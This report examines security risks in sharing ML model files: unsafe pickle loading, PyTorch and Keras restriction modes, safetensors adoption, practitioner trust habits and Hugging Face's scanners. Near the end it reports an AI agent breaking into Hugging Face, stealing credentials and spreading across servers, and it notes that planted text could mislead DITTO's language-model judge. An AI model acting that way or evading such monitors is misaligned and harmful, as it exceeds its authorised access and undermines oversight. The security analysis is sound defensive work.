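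Once developers offer a mode for untrusted files, they take on some responsibility for it. PyTorch's developers call `weights_only=True` "secure to our knowledge" in their policy, and when researchers found ways around the restriction, they treated these as vulnerabilities and fixed them. In October 2025 they described the mode's limits on the documentation page *Serialization semantics*. The restricted mode doesn't stop a file from crashing the program or using up its resources, and it may not prevent every memory error. A file that loads correctly can also contain unexpected values that cause a memory error later, in the user's own code. The flaw that became public in January 2026 was a memory error of the kind they had warned about.

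Google's security team and Keras's developers took different views of this responsibility when `safe_mode` turned out to have no effect on old HDF5 files. Google's team declined to act, told Digregorio and colleagues that it did not speak for Keras's developers, and suggested asking them. Keras was behaving as documented, since its documentation said the setting applied only to the newer format.

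OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), the advisory that followed on 19 September, rates the flaw as high severity and includes the original report. The person who reported it had asked several colleagues who were security researchers what they expected `safe_mode=True` to do with an old file. None expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation. The person requested an error message, and Keras's developers went further by applying the restriction to old files.

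Both decisions are defensible. Google's team had seen researchers get around `safe_mode` repeatedly, and promising protection it couldn't guarantee might have encouraged people to open riskier files. But someone who sets an option called `safe_mode` to `True` has reason to expect protection, and the developers could close this gap with little work.

### How many models would restriction block?

Maintainers would have little reason to keep unsafe loading if restricted loading worked for almost every model. In their PickleBall study, Kellas and colleagues investigated whether it does, starting with how common pickle files still were on Hugging Face. They examined ten points in time over about two years, using two existing datasets for 2023 and their own measurements from August 2024, November 2024 and March 2025. They included only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and the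 number of these rose from 2,296 at the first measurement to 16,661 at the last.

At the last measurement, 44.9% of these repositories contained pickle files. Together they had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, and that number was rising. Repositories that offered only pickle accounted for over 400 million of those downloads and included 29 of the hub's 100 most downloaded models, as well as more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. A user who avoided pickle entirely would have had to give up many well-known models.

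Kellas and colleagues found that restricted loading would reject a model in 15.4% of the pickle-only repositories they checked. They compared the functions named in each file with PyTorch's list, without loading the models. They covered only the most popular third of pickle-only repositories, so the rate for the rest could be different.

Researchers tested PickleBall on harmless models from 16 libraries and on a set of malicious models. They made two of the malicious models themselves to get past scanners and took the rest from Hugging Face. For comparison, they ran PyTorch's restricted loader and two scanners, ModelScan and ModelTracer, on the same files. ModelScan inspects a file without loading it, while ModelTracer loads the file and monitors what it does.

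| Tool | Malicious models caught (of 84) | Harmless models accepted (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 |

The restricted loader opened every harmless model from twelve of the libraries and none from the other four, which were flair, PyAnnote (for audio), and YOLOv5 and YOLOv11 (for detecting objects in images). A user of one of the twelve could adopt the restriction without noticing, but a user of flair or YOLO would conclude that it doesn't work at all. The overall acceptance rate of 62.3% therefore depends heavily on how many models Kellas and colleagues took from each library.

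PickleBall opened 46 of the 95 harmless models that the restricted loader rejected, including 17 of flair's 18. It did worse on YOLOv11, opening 15 of 51. Many of those files referred to the same class by different names, so the name in the file didn't match the one on PickleBall's list. PickleBall also failed on two speech models that the restricted loader had accepted, because those models opened another pickle file while running.

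PickleBall loads more models partly because, when a file refers to something off its list, it substitutes a harmless placeholder instead of immediately rejecting the file. It stops only if something tries to use the placeholder. For example, a model may contain a record of how its publisher trained it, which isn't needed to run it. Kellas and colleagues ran the models with placeholders on larger sets of test data, and the results matched those from ordinary loading.

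PickleBall added little delay. It took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library and had to repeat the analysis only when the library changed. Kellas and colleagues found that it slowed loading by 2.62% on average compared with the version of pickle written in Python. Python normally uses a faster version written in C, so some users would notice a bigger slowdown. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five of the libraries by hand, changing roughly 10 to 100 lines in each, because the analysis tool couldn't interpret the original code correctly.

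These results show that maintainers don't have to choose between PyTorch's fixed list and no restriction. They are weaker evidence of how well PickleBall would block a new attack, because most of the malicious files came from people who had no reason to plan for it. Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that misused the permitted functions, but they did not rule one out.

### How widely people use safetensors

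Safetensors files don't call any functions, so the format avoids the problem of permitted functions. Estimates of its adoption vary widely, largely because they measure different things.

Suppose a hub has 100 repositories. Twenty contain only pickle files, 40 contain only safetensors files, and 40 contain both. A researcher could correctly report that 60% of the repositories use pickle, 80% use safetensors, or 40% have moved to safetensors completely. Counting downloads instead of repositories would give different figures again, because a few popular repositories would dominate.

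Kellas and colleagues' figure of 44.9% is of the first kind, and it agrees with earlier estimates of 41% to 55%. The remaining 55.1% may not all use safetensors, since a repository without pickle might use GGUF or another format. Some of the 44.9% also have safetensors files, and these repositories accounted for about 1.7 billion of the monthly downloads from repositories with pickle files. We can't tell from a repository's download count which format people used.

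The figure also covers only popular models, roughly 1% of those on the hub at the time. Kellas and colleagues identified formats by file extension, so a small extra file could put a repository in the pickle group. They found models based on Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with a pickle file of training settings, although the companies behind the original models had released them in safetensors. A user who needs only the weights can ignore the settings file, but the repository still counts as one with pickle.

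The most useful figure for someone deciding whether to stop accepting pickle is the share of the models they need that are available only in that format. How often people's software opens a pickle file is the most useful figure for estimating the danger to the public. Both figures differ from the share of repositories that contain a pickle file.

Control of safetensors has also changed. The format, which Hugging Face developed, joined the PyTorch Foundation on 8 April 2026. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation and also hosts PyTorch and DeepSpeed. Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) calls safetensors one of the most widely adopted formats of its type but gives no numbers. In it, Luc Georges and Lysandre Debut of Hugging Face call the move a step towards "using a safe serialization format everywhere by default".

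Shared control of the format may reassure companies that don't want to depend on one firm. Convenience may matter more to individual programmers. A later release of PyTorch lets `torch.load` open safetensors files directly, so users no longer have to install another library. The developers label this feature unstable, meaning they may still change how it works.

### What a change costs, and who pays

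Converting a model to safetensors takes little work if the file holds only ordinary tensors. The publisher loads the model, saves the weights in the new format, and checks that the results are the same. The publisher often keeps the old pickle file too, so that older software still works. For a model the size of Qwen3.8-27B, this means storing and uploading another 54 gigabytes. Anyone whose software still loads the pickle file also remains at risk.

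Replacing unsafe loading is harder if a library saves whole Python objects. Its maintainers have to separate the weights from everything else, store the rest in some other way, and write code that rebuilds the model. They may also have to support files that users saved years ago. If a model's publisher no longer maintains it, there may be nobody willing to publish a converted copy, and each user then has to convert the model or do without it.

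Updating PyTorch can also be difficult. In *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, someone who couldn't move to version 2.6 tried to copy ten changes from it into the older version and ran into a series of errors. The reply advised against this and pointed out that the flaw they were trying to fix matters only to people who load untrusted models. That is correct, but people who do load such models still have no fix for the old version.

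Unrestricted loading preserves compatibility with older files. A researcher who wants to repeat an experiment from 2021 may have only a pickled model. If PyTorch removed unrestricted loading, the researcher could install an old version, which would open the file without restriction and might have other security flaws that have since been fixed. Many people also use `torch.load` for checkpoints they saved themselves. For them, a rejected file can interrupt a long training run without preventing any attack, although the ByteDance incident showed that someone inside an organisation can tamper with its files.

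These are good reasons to let a user turn off the restriction for a particular file, but weaker reasons for a library to turn it off for everyone. Flair's maintainers could approve the names that flair models need, and PyTorch lets a library do this temporarily while it loads a model. The 18 flair models in Kellas and colleagues' test used 34 names in total. The maintainers wrote much of the code involved, so they could probably judge those names faster than any user, and they would need to do it only once per version. They would also have to confirm that an attacker couldn't misuse the approved functions, which takes some security expertise.

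Maintainers have little incentive to restrict unsafe loading. If a new version can't open popular models, they get complaints immediately, and they can stop them by editing a line or two. If a malicious file later runs on someone's computer, the user bears the loss, and the security policy probably makes the user responsible for having trusted the file. PyTorch's developers had to accept some complaints to change their default. A project that turns the restriction back off avoids those complaints but passes the risk to its users.

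Users can override a library that asks for `weights_only=False` by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1, which makes PyTorch apply the restriction anyway. The corresponding variable for turning the restriction off affects only calls that don't specify a setting. The stricter variable is easy to set, but flair's models will no longer load with it on.

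## What makes practitioners believe a downloaded model is safe?

Library maintainers leave users to decide which models to trust. Users mostly go by a model's popularity, its publisher's name and whether it works on their task. They also feel safer if a loading option has a reassuring name or the hub scans the model's files. Many know that opening a model can run code, so ignorance alone doesn't explain why they check so little.

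### How engineers choose a model

*An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2022) examined eight model hubs and concluded that their defences were insufficient. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023), several of the same researchers contacted 100 of the people who had contributed the most models to Hugging Face and interviewed twelve about how they choose models.

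The twelve practitioners described similar routines. They decide whether an existing model could do the job, pick a candidate, usually fine-tune it, test it on their own task, and then use it. Almost all of them considered popularity important, and most took it as a sign of community trust. They often picked models from companies like Google and Meta because the training data were "carefully cleaned" and the models were easy to fine-tune. These are good reasons to expect an accurate model, but they have little to do with whether the file is safe to open.

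An engineer who tests a downloaded model on their own task will find out if it performs badly. But the test comes too late to protect the computer, because the engineer has to load the model first.

Ten of the twelve practitioners complained that information about models was missing, and nine complained that models performed differently from what their publishers claimed. Only three raised security or privacy risks. The others may have known about these risks without considering them a problem in their own work.

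Engineers often had no way to check a publisher's identity on Hugging Face. Jiang and colleagues found that the site had verified 199 of 6,243 organisations (3.19%). Only 132 of 63,182 repositories (0.21%) contained signed changes, which let a user confirm who made them. These figures date from around August 2022.

At an industry meeting in September 2024, a security specialist said it was still an open problem to verify that a downloaded model comes from its claimed author and that nobody has tampered with it (*S3C2 Summit 2024-09*, 2025). *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports that a year later, organisations still found it hard to choose outside models they could trust.

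More recent interviews suggest that people rely heavily on each other. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers about how they choose language models. One said, "I trust peers even more than third-party companies, and then the company." Several wait to use a model until others have started using it. Five of the eight were guided by cost, and five knew little or nothing about leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by test score. Eight people are too few to estimate how common any of these habits is.

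A model's name is another cue, but it may reveal little about the model's origin. Practitioners surveyed for *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) preferred names that describe how a model works and what it does, and cared less about whether the name describes how it was made.

### Why several good signs may amount to one

Models with many downloads also tend to have long descriptions and plenty of example code, so anyone who counts these as three separate reasons for confidence overestimates the evidence. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), the most popular 10% of Hugging Face models had longer descriptions, more code examples, and more links to code and research papers than the least popular 80%. Good documentation may attract users, or publishers of popular models may have more reason to write it. An impostor can also copy a description word for word.

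These signs aren't reliable guides to quality either. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) advises against choosing a model by downloads or likes alone, citing a popular sentiment-analysis model that ranked 266th on one test. Some models with detailed documentation also did no better than models with less. Popularity is probably an even worse guide to whether a model has a backdoor, because users can notice inaccuracy but most would never trigger a backdoor.

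### The checks missing from developers' code

Interviews depend on what people remember and choose to mention, so practitioners' code is also useful evidence. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in the code of 5,040 projects.

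They then traced model names through 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 projects, following each name from where the developer had written it to the function that used it. They looked for patterns that recurred across projects. None of these patterns included a step that compared the model file's hash or verified its origin. Some programs did check a condition before loading a model, but for a practical purpose, such as finding out whether the model was already on the computer.

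Nguyen and colleagues also identified 533 places where a program could load a flagged file unsafely. In 272 of them, the developer had used a function that the researchers classed as having no safeguard. In the other 261, the developer had either left out an available safeguard or turned it off. Leaving out a safeguard and turning one off are different decisions, because recent versions of PyTorch restrict loading unless the developer turns the restriction off.

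This is good evidence that automatic checks are rare, but it doesn't show how many people are in danger. A flagged model may be harmless, and a model's name in a program doesn't prove that anyone ran it. The most common name was that of a test model from Hugging Face itself. A search for common patterns would also miss a check that only a few projects perform, and a code search can't find checks that people do by hand before writing the code.

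### How a setting's name affects confidence

Digregorio and colleagues, who found the flaws in Keras and Skops, also surveyed practitioners about how safe they feel when they load a shared model. They recruited people through social media and by contacting professionals directly, without revealing that the survey was about security. Of the 62 people who completed it, the results cover only the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Nine of those 53 worked mainly in cybersecurity.

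The respondents saw four short Python scripts that loaded a model, two with Keras and two with PyTorch. They rated their comfort with each from 1 to 10 and gave reasons for any discomfort, which could include ethical concerns or biased data as well as security.

| Setting in the script | Mean comfort | Worried that the file could run code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
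| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Both increases in comfort were statistically significant (*p* ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹ for Keras and 0.005 for PyTorch). They were also partly justified, since both settings block some attacks. But both settings had flaws that let files run code anyway, and few respondents allowed for that possibility in Keras. With `safe_mode` on, four of the nine cybersecurity specialists still worried about it, compared with four of the other 44 respondents.

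Either script with the protection off could let a malicious file run code, but 44 people worried about this in Keras and only 28 in PyTorch. The setting names may be part of the reason. `safe_mode=False` is an obvious warning, while `weights_only=False` sounds like a choice about how much of the file to load. The survey can't confirm this, because the scripts used different libraries and respondents may have known one better than the other.

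Of the 53 respondents, 39 (73.6%) said that using a hub with security scanners, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable. The question mentioned both the hub and its scanners, so we can't tell which of the two reassured them.

Digregorio and colleagues describe their results as indicative rather than representative because the sample was small. Respondents also saw two versions of each script that differed mainly in one setting, so some may have guessed what the researchers were testing and exaggerated the difference. The survey measured how people said they felt, which may not match what they do when a deadline is close.

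### What developers think the trust flag does

The setting that lets Transformers run Python files from a model's repository has a less reassuring name, `trust_remote_code`. Most models don't need it. Siddiq and colleagues, who identified custom code by a tag or by certain file names, found it in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). The share was higher on two smaller hubs, at 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope.

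People who try new language models probably encounter the setting more often than these percentages suggest. About 64% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code were for generating text. The number of new ones peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen3.

To learn what developers think of the setting, Siddiq and colleagues searched GitHub, Stack Overflow and the Hugging Face and PyTorch forums for `trust_remote_code` and its PyTorch Hub equivalent, `trust_repo`. GitHub returned more than 13,000 problem reports and 4,000 proposed code changes, so they kept only those with one of the terms in the title. Two researchers then judged which posts were relevant. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and a senior researcher settled their disagreements.

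This left 612 discussions, 519 of them problem reports or proposed changes on GitHub. The researchers read each one and labelled the concerns in it, without a fixed list of labels, then grouped the labels into themes. They found three main misunderstandings:

- Many users thought the flag only gave permission to load metadata (descriptive information about the model), when it actually lets the repository's code run.
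- Some confused it with choosing a fixed version of the repository, and believed that doing one automatically did the other.
- Some assumed that it worked the same way for every model and library.

Other developers understood the danger well. They worried about malicious code, or edited model files by hand to avoid turning on the flag. Many just wanted their software to work, and complained about unhelpful error messages or asked maintainers to add the model's code to the official library.

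These discussions show that each misunderstanding exists, but not how common it is among users in general. People usually post when something goes wrong. Someone who copies a line with `trust_remote_code=True` from a model's description and gets a working model has no reason to write about it.

Siddiq and colleagues also ran tools that look for weaknesses in the custom code, though a warning from these tools doesn't mean a model is malicious. One tool, Bandit, flagged 2,824 of the Hugging Face repositories. About 78% of its warnings were about `assert` statements, which programmers use to stop a program when something isn't as expected. Another, Semgrep, mostly warned about functions that load pickled data, which are risky but common in legitimate PyTorch projects.

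YARA, a tool for finding known malware, produced mostly irrelevant matches on Hugging Face. About 83% of its matches were for a file format used in 3D visualisation. Four scanners designed for malware or model files found nothing in the code that could run during loading, but this isn't strong evidence that the code was harmless, because those scanners mainly examine saved models rather than Python files.

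### Why do people skip checks?

Practitioners believe a downloaded model is safe partly out of ignorance. Some developers misunderstand the trust flag, and 25 of the 53 survey respondents didn't express concern about code execution when PyTorch's restriction was off. But 44 of the same 53 expressed concern when `safe_mode` was off, so most knew that a model file could run code. They may not have known which settings allow it.

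Some practitioners know the risk and accept it for convenience. The developer who proposed turning off PyTorch's restriction for Bark, for example, had seen the warning about code execution and went ahead anyway.

It is often hard to tell from behaviour alone whether practitioners are acting out of convenience. Hugging Face has a tool that converts a PyTorch model to safetensors and offers the new file to the repository's owner. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, found that 83.5% of these offers were still open and owners had accepted only 13.9%. Anyone can request a conversion of any public model, so many owners may never have asked for one, and the low acceptance rate is not clear evidence that they are indifferent to security.

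Some owners also had reason to be careful. Casey and colleagues read the 27 offers that had at least two human comments and found that a key concern was whether the converted model still worked. Some converted files failed to load or performed worse. In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could hijack the conversion service, so accepting its files also required trust. One developer put convenience first, writing that the point of safetensors was faster loading more than "precaution".

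People also rely on others to check models. The interviewees who treated popularity as community trust did this, as did the researchers who waited for others to try a model first. This works well for faults that users notice, such as crashes, but badly for a file that quietly copies passwords, because thousands of people could use it without having anything to report. It also fails if everyone waits for someone else to check. Most repositories have so few downloads that there may be no community to rely on.

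Finally, skipping a check can be reasonable. Suppose checking a model takes an hour of an engineer's time, worth $100, and a malicious file would cost the company $50,000. Even if the check always worked, it would be worth doing only if more than one in 500 such files were malicious. The risk is probably much lower than that for a well-known company's official model, but it might not be for a model from a stranger's week-old account. None of these studies asked people how likely they thought an attack was, so we don't know how many reason this way.

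The evidence shows that ignorance isn't the whole explanation, and that other people's choices and reassuring labels affect confidence. It can't establish whether developers act out of convenience or because they judge the risk to be low, since both can lead them to write the same line of code. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers had put ease of use ahead of security or didn't know enough about the risk, and they recommend surveying developers.

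In an experiment, researchers could give developers the same model to load and randomly vary the apparent publisher and the time a check takes. If developers checked more when it took one click instead of an hour, convenience would be part of the explanation. If they checked more when they didn't know the publisher, they would be adjusting to the risk. Telling some of them that nobody had scanned the file would show how much they had been relying on the hub.

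## What do hubs check, and what do their labels mean?

Hugging Face scans and labels uploaded files. A "Safe" label means that no scanner reported a problem, and a file can get that label even if none of the scanners supports its format. A warning means that at least one scanner found something suspicious, though what it found is often harmless. Most other hubs document no scanning.

### From upload to label

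Suppose the lease firm uploads its fine-tuned model to Hugging Face as a pickle file. The upload creates a commit, a recorded change to the repository. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, every commit triggers a scan.

ClamAV, a general antivirus program, checks the file for known malware, but Hugging Face acknowledges that it "doesn't cover pickle exploits". The hub checks for those with PickleScan, which it develops with Microsoft. PickleScan reads the instructions in a pickle file without carrying them out, and lists the functions that the file would import. It compares these with lists of safe and dangerous functions, and the hub shows the imports to visitors. Another program, TruffleHog, looks for passwords and access keys that the firm may have left in the repository by mistake, which protects the firm more than the people who download its model.

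Outside companies also scan the files. Protect AI has done so since October 2024, according to its *4M Models Scanned*, and compares each file with a catalogue of threats to particular formats. JFrog's scanner looks for code in a model file and then analyses what the code does, because such code "is not always malicious" (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner*). VirusTotal (2025) announced in October 2025 that it was joining them, and the hub now checks files against VirusTotal's malware database.

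Each scanner gives its own result, and Hugging Face uses the most severe one as the final label. If one file is unsafe, visitors see a warning about the repository until the owner removes the file. A program that requests an older version of the repository could presumably still download the removed file.

A file with no label is harder to interpret, because the scan may be waiting, running or broken. Scans normally take no more than a few minutes, but some popular files have no valid result. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of pickle scanners, examined Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. It found 9,544 pickle files, of which 685 (7.2%) had no valid scan result. One of the 685, from IBM, had 2.6 million downloads a month.

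Hugging Face could avoid much of this work by banning pickle. It discussed the idea when it announced a partnership with the security company Wiz, but decided "for now" to allow pickle files, scan them and label the dangerous ones. Like library maintainers, it said that many people still use the format. It also complained that large technology companies had contributed little to a solution, and said it might eventually stop supporting pickle. Meanwhile, it advises people to know who made a model and to keep pickle files out of production systems.

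None of these scanners tests what a model does once it is running. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the hub had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed their safeguards. Such a model can be safe to open. The hub's content policy forbids models designed for breaking into computers, and in October the hub removed one that its publisher had advertised for that purpose. The hub enforces this policy separately from scanning, and Stokel-Walker found similar models still available.

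### Hubs that scan less

Siddiq and colleagues compared the protections that five hubs describe in their documentation, and Digregorio and colleagues made a similar comparison that included Kaggle. Both found that only Hugging Face documents automatic scanning.

| Hub | Who can publish | Documented scanning | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Anyone | Malware, pickle, secrets, outside scanners | Labels and warnings |
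| ModelScope | Anyone | None | Warning about remote code, after download |
| OpenCSG | Anyone | None | Community guidelines |
| Kaggle | Anyone | None | Isolated notebooks |
| PyTorch Hub | Anyone with a public GitHub repository | None | Prompt before running a repository's code |
| OpenMMLab | People whose contributions the maintainers accept | None | Human review |

"None" means that a user has no check results to consult. The hub may still check files without documenting it.

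Kaggle lets people run models in notebooks on its own computers, isolated from the user's machine. A malicious file opened there can do only limited damage, but someone who downloads the same file to a laptop loses that protection. The PyTorch team reviews the models it lists on PyTorch Hub's official page, but `torch.hub.load` also accepts unlisted repositories.

OpenMMLab's maintainers review every contribution before accepting it. A person can notice what a scanner has no rule for, such as code with no obvious purpose. But OpenMMLab had only 16 repositories in Siddiq and colleagues' study. Hugging Face grew by about 840,000 model repositories between the start of 2026 and late November, or more than 2,500 a day. If each took an hour to review, the hub would need about 320 reviewers working eight hours a day, including weekends, and more to review changes to older repositories.

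### A test with eleven files

To test Hugging Face's labels, Digregorio and colleagues asked the company for permission to upload harmful models. Six of their files exploited the flaws they had discovered in Keras and Skops, and a seventh used a Keras Lambda layer to start another program. The flaws had been public for several weeks by then. The researchers also uploaded four harmless Keras models, two of which had a Lambda layer that did nothing.

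| Files | Number | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful Keras models | 4 | 3 "Unsafe", 1 with no label |
| Harmful Skops models | 2 | "Safe" |
| Harmful pickle file aimed at Skops users | 1 | "Unsafe" |
| Harmless Keras models with a Lambda layer | 2 | "Unsafe" |
| Harmless Keras models without one | 2 | "Safe" |

The two Skops models passed the scans because no scanner supported the format, although Hugging Face had introduced it. JFrog's result was "not a model" and Protect AI's was "No issue". Neither result was a warning, so the final label was "Safe". A label of "Not checked" would have been accurate, and visitors would have known to be careful.

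The scanners often disagreed about the Keras models. Protect AI and JFrog each caught one that the other missed, so using the most severe result helped. But that rule also passed on JFrog's mistakes. JFrog classed the harmless Lambda layers as unsafe and described them as containing malicious code, while Protect AI called them only suspicious.

Protect AI's success is also weak evidence that it would catch an attack nobody has reported. After the Keras flaw became public, Hugging Face announced new Protect AI rules and cited that flaw as an example of what they could detect. We also can't estimate an overall error rate from the test, because Digregorio and colleagues chose the files to probe for weaknesses.

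### A flag is not a confirmed attack

By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions from 1.41 million repositories. Digregorio and colleagues cite a Hugging Face report that these scans identified 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Coverage has grown since. VirusTotal continuously scans more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories, according to *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, Plushcap's summary of Hugging Face's announcement.

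The 51,700 Hugging Face models with reported issues were not necessarily malicious. A scanner reports an issue if a file contains something that could be dangerous, such as a Lambda layer, and many legitimate models contain such things. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns customers that Hugging Face marks some non-malicious models as dangerous and leaves some malicious ones unmarked.

Of the pickle files with a valid result in Qin and colleagues' sample, 5,840 had the label "safe", 2,998 had "caution" and 21 had "unsafe". The researchers inspected the instructions in all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO, the object detection model, and used a standard Python function called `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name. YOLO needs it to rebuild a layer of the network. An attacker could use it too, so PickleScan treats it as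 dangerous.

Researchers can also be wrong about a file. Qin and colleagues reused the malicious models from the PickleBall study but removed one, a tweet sentiment model. They had examined it and run it in isolation, and concluded that it was harmless.

### Fewer false alarms

A scanner that looks for forbidden functions misses any dangerous function not on its list. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes a scanner that uses a list of permitted functions instead. Like PyTorch's restricted loader, that scanner rejects many legitimate models.

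Qin and colleagues built DITTO to look at how a file uses a function as well as which function it is. DITTO works in four steps:

1. It has the usual machine learning library begin loading the file, so that it finds the same pickle instructions that the library would carry out.
2. It intercepts those instructions and simulates the pickle machine, recording each risky step without performing it.
3. It discards the routine steps, which shortens the record by almost 90% on average.
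4. It gives the rest to a language model, which judges whether the steps are consistent with rebuilding a model.

The researchers compared DITTO with three existing scanners on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones. The error rates in the table cover only the files each scanner could process.

| Scanner | Files processed (of 1,051) | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
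|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 |

Fickling flagged nearly everything because its default list permits only a few basic Python functions. PickleScan missed no malicious files among those it could process, but its users would have had to investigate more than a quarter of the harmless files. DITTO took about 20 times as long as PickleScan, but computing time is hardly an obstacle, since at 4.2 seconds per file it could scan all 9,544 pickle files in the Hugging Face sample in about 11 hours.

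DITTO's advantage is probably smaller in practice. The researchers built the test collection themselves and included files chosen because other scanners failed on them, such as the 21 wrongly labelled "unsafe". The sample of malicious files is also small. If DITTO actually missed 3% of such files, it would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 92.

DITTO's results also depend on which language model it uses. With the researchers' default model, it caught all 92 malicious files. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of them, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker might also put text in a file to mislead the language model. This didn't work in the researchers' preliminary test, but they acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt could succeed.

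Attackers can evade scanners. They can run the same public scanners before uploading a file and keep changing the file until the scanners find nothing, so a scanner's results on old attacks tend to overstate its protection against new ones.

### When malicious files are rare

Even an excellent scanner produces mostly false alarms if very few repositories are malicious. Suppose that 1 repository in 50,000 is malicious, and that a scanner catches every malicious one but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 50,000 repositories, it flags the malicious one and about 500 harmless ones. A flagged repository then has about a 1 in 501 chance of being malicious, or 0.2%.

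The 1 in 50,000 figure is an assumption. If the true figure were 1 in 1,000, there would be about ten false alarms for each malicious repository, and reviewing every alert would be easy to justify. Nobody can measure the true figure with scanners alone, because the count leaves out malicious files they miss.

Under the original assumption, scanning all 3.27 million model repositories on Hugging Face would find about 65 malicious ones and raise 32,700 false alarms. If a specialist who costs $100 an hour needs half an hour to review each alert, the review would take about 16,400 hours and cost $1.6 million, or roughly $25,000 per malicious repository. A hub might reasonably pay that, since one malicious file can harm many users. But the specialists would see about 500 false alarms for every malicious repository, and people who see that many tend to stop looking carefully.

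A warning is still useful to someone deciding whether to download a model, because it raises the chance that the repository is malicious from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 501. For the company in the earlier example, which would lose $50,000 to a malicious file, the expected loss rises from $1 to about $100. A $50 review is worth paying for if it can determine whether the file is malicious, although choosing a similar model without a warning may be cheaper. A clean result changes the decision less, because the expected loss was already only $1.

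Hubs can reduce false alarms by checking flagged files again with a different method, as JFrog does. If the second check cleared 99% of the harmless files, only five false alarms would remain for each malicious repository. The second check helps only if it doesn't flag the same harmless files as the first. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all flagged the same 21 harmless files, so rechecking those files with another of the three would not have cleared any of them.

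Hugging Face's rule of using the most severe scanner result means that it misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. If four scanners each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files, and their mistakes are unrelated, almost 4% of harmless files get a warning. That is nearly 2,000 false alarms for each malicious repository, which gives users more reason to ignore the warnings.

### Badges and names

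Hugging Face also gives some organisations a verified badge. Siddiq and colleagues explain that the badge confirms the organisation's identity and is not a security audit. A user who sees it on a company's page can be more confident that the company runs the account, but not that anyone has examined its models.

Files from well-known publishers can have warnings too. In Qin and colleagues' sample, the most popular file with a "caution" label came from NVIDIA and had 1.5 million downloads a month. The badge doesn't help if an attacker takes over the account, because it stays on the page until someone notices the takeover. A program that downloads a model by name doesn't check badges.

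Badges are most useful against look-alike names, because a person comparing two accounts whose names differ by one letter can see which has the badge. Badges don't help with the volunteer who quantized the lease model, since most volunteers have no organisation to verify. Attackers who use look-alike names on other software hubs may also be active on Hugging Face. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that researchers at the security company HiddenLayer linked a malicious campaign on Hugging Face to a typosquatting campaign on npm, a hub for JavaScript software. They based the link on shared servers and other infrastructure, and nobody has confirmed who was responsible.

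An abandoned name can be more dangerous than a look-alike, because the user doesn't have to make a mistake. Suppose the lease firm closes its account and the hub lets a stranger register the same name. The stranger creates a repository with the old model's name and uploads a different model. Tutorials and programs that refer to the original now lead to the stranger's files, and a user who checks the spelling will find it correct. A hub can prevent this by never reissuing a name.

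Users can protect themselves by having their programs request an exact version of the repository. The stranger's repository wouldn't contain that version, so the download would fail. This also protects against malicious updates from a hijacked account, as long as the version the user chose was good.

### Relying on one company

All of these protections depend on the hub itself being secure. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the agent got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how the company processed datasets. It then stole credentials and spread to several internal groups of servers over a weekend. When it published the disclosure, the company didn't know which AI model was behind the attack, but it turned out to be OpenAI's. Willison (2026) describes the break-in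 as accidental.

In a similar earlier case, researchers from Wiz used a pickle file to run their own code inside Hugging Face's systems, and the company fixed the weaknesses they reported. A hub that processes or runs uploaded files faces the same dangers as its users.

In its disclosure, Hugging Face said it had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or applications, and that it had verified that its own software packages were clean. The second statement is stronger, because a company can fail to find evidence by not looking everywhere.

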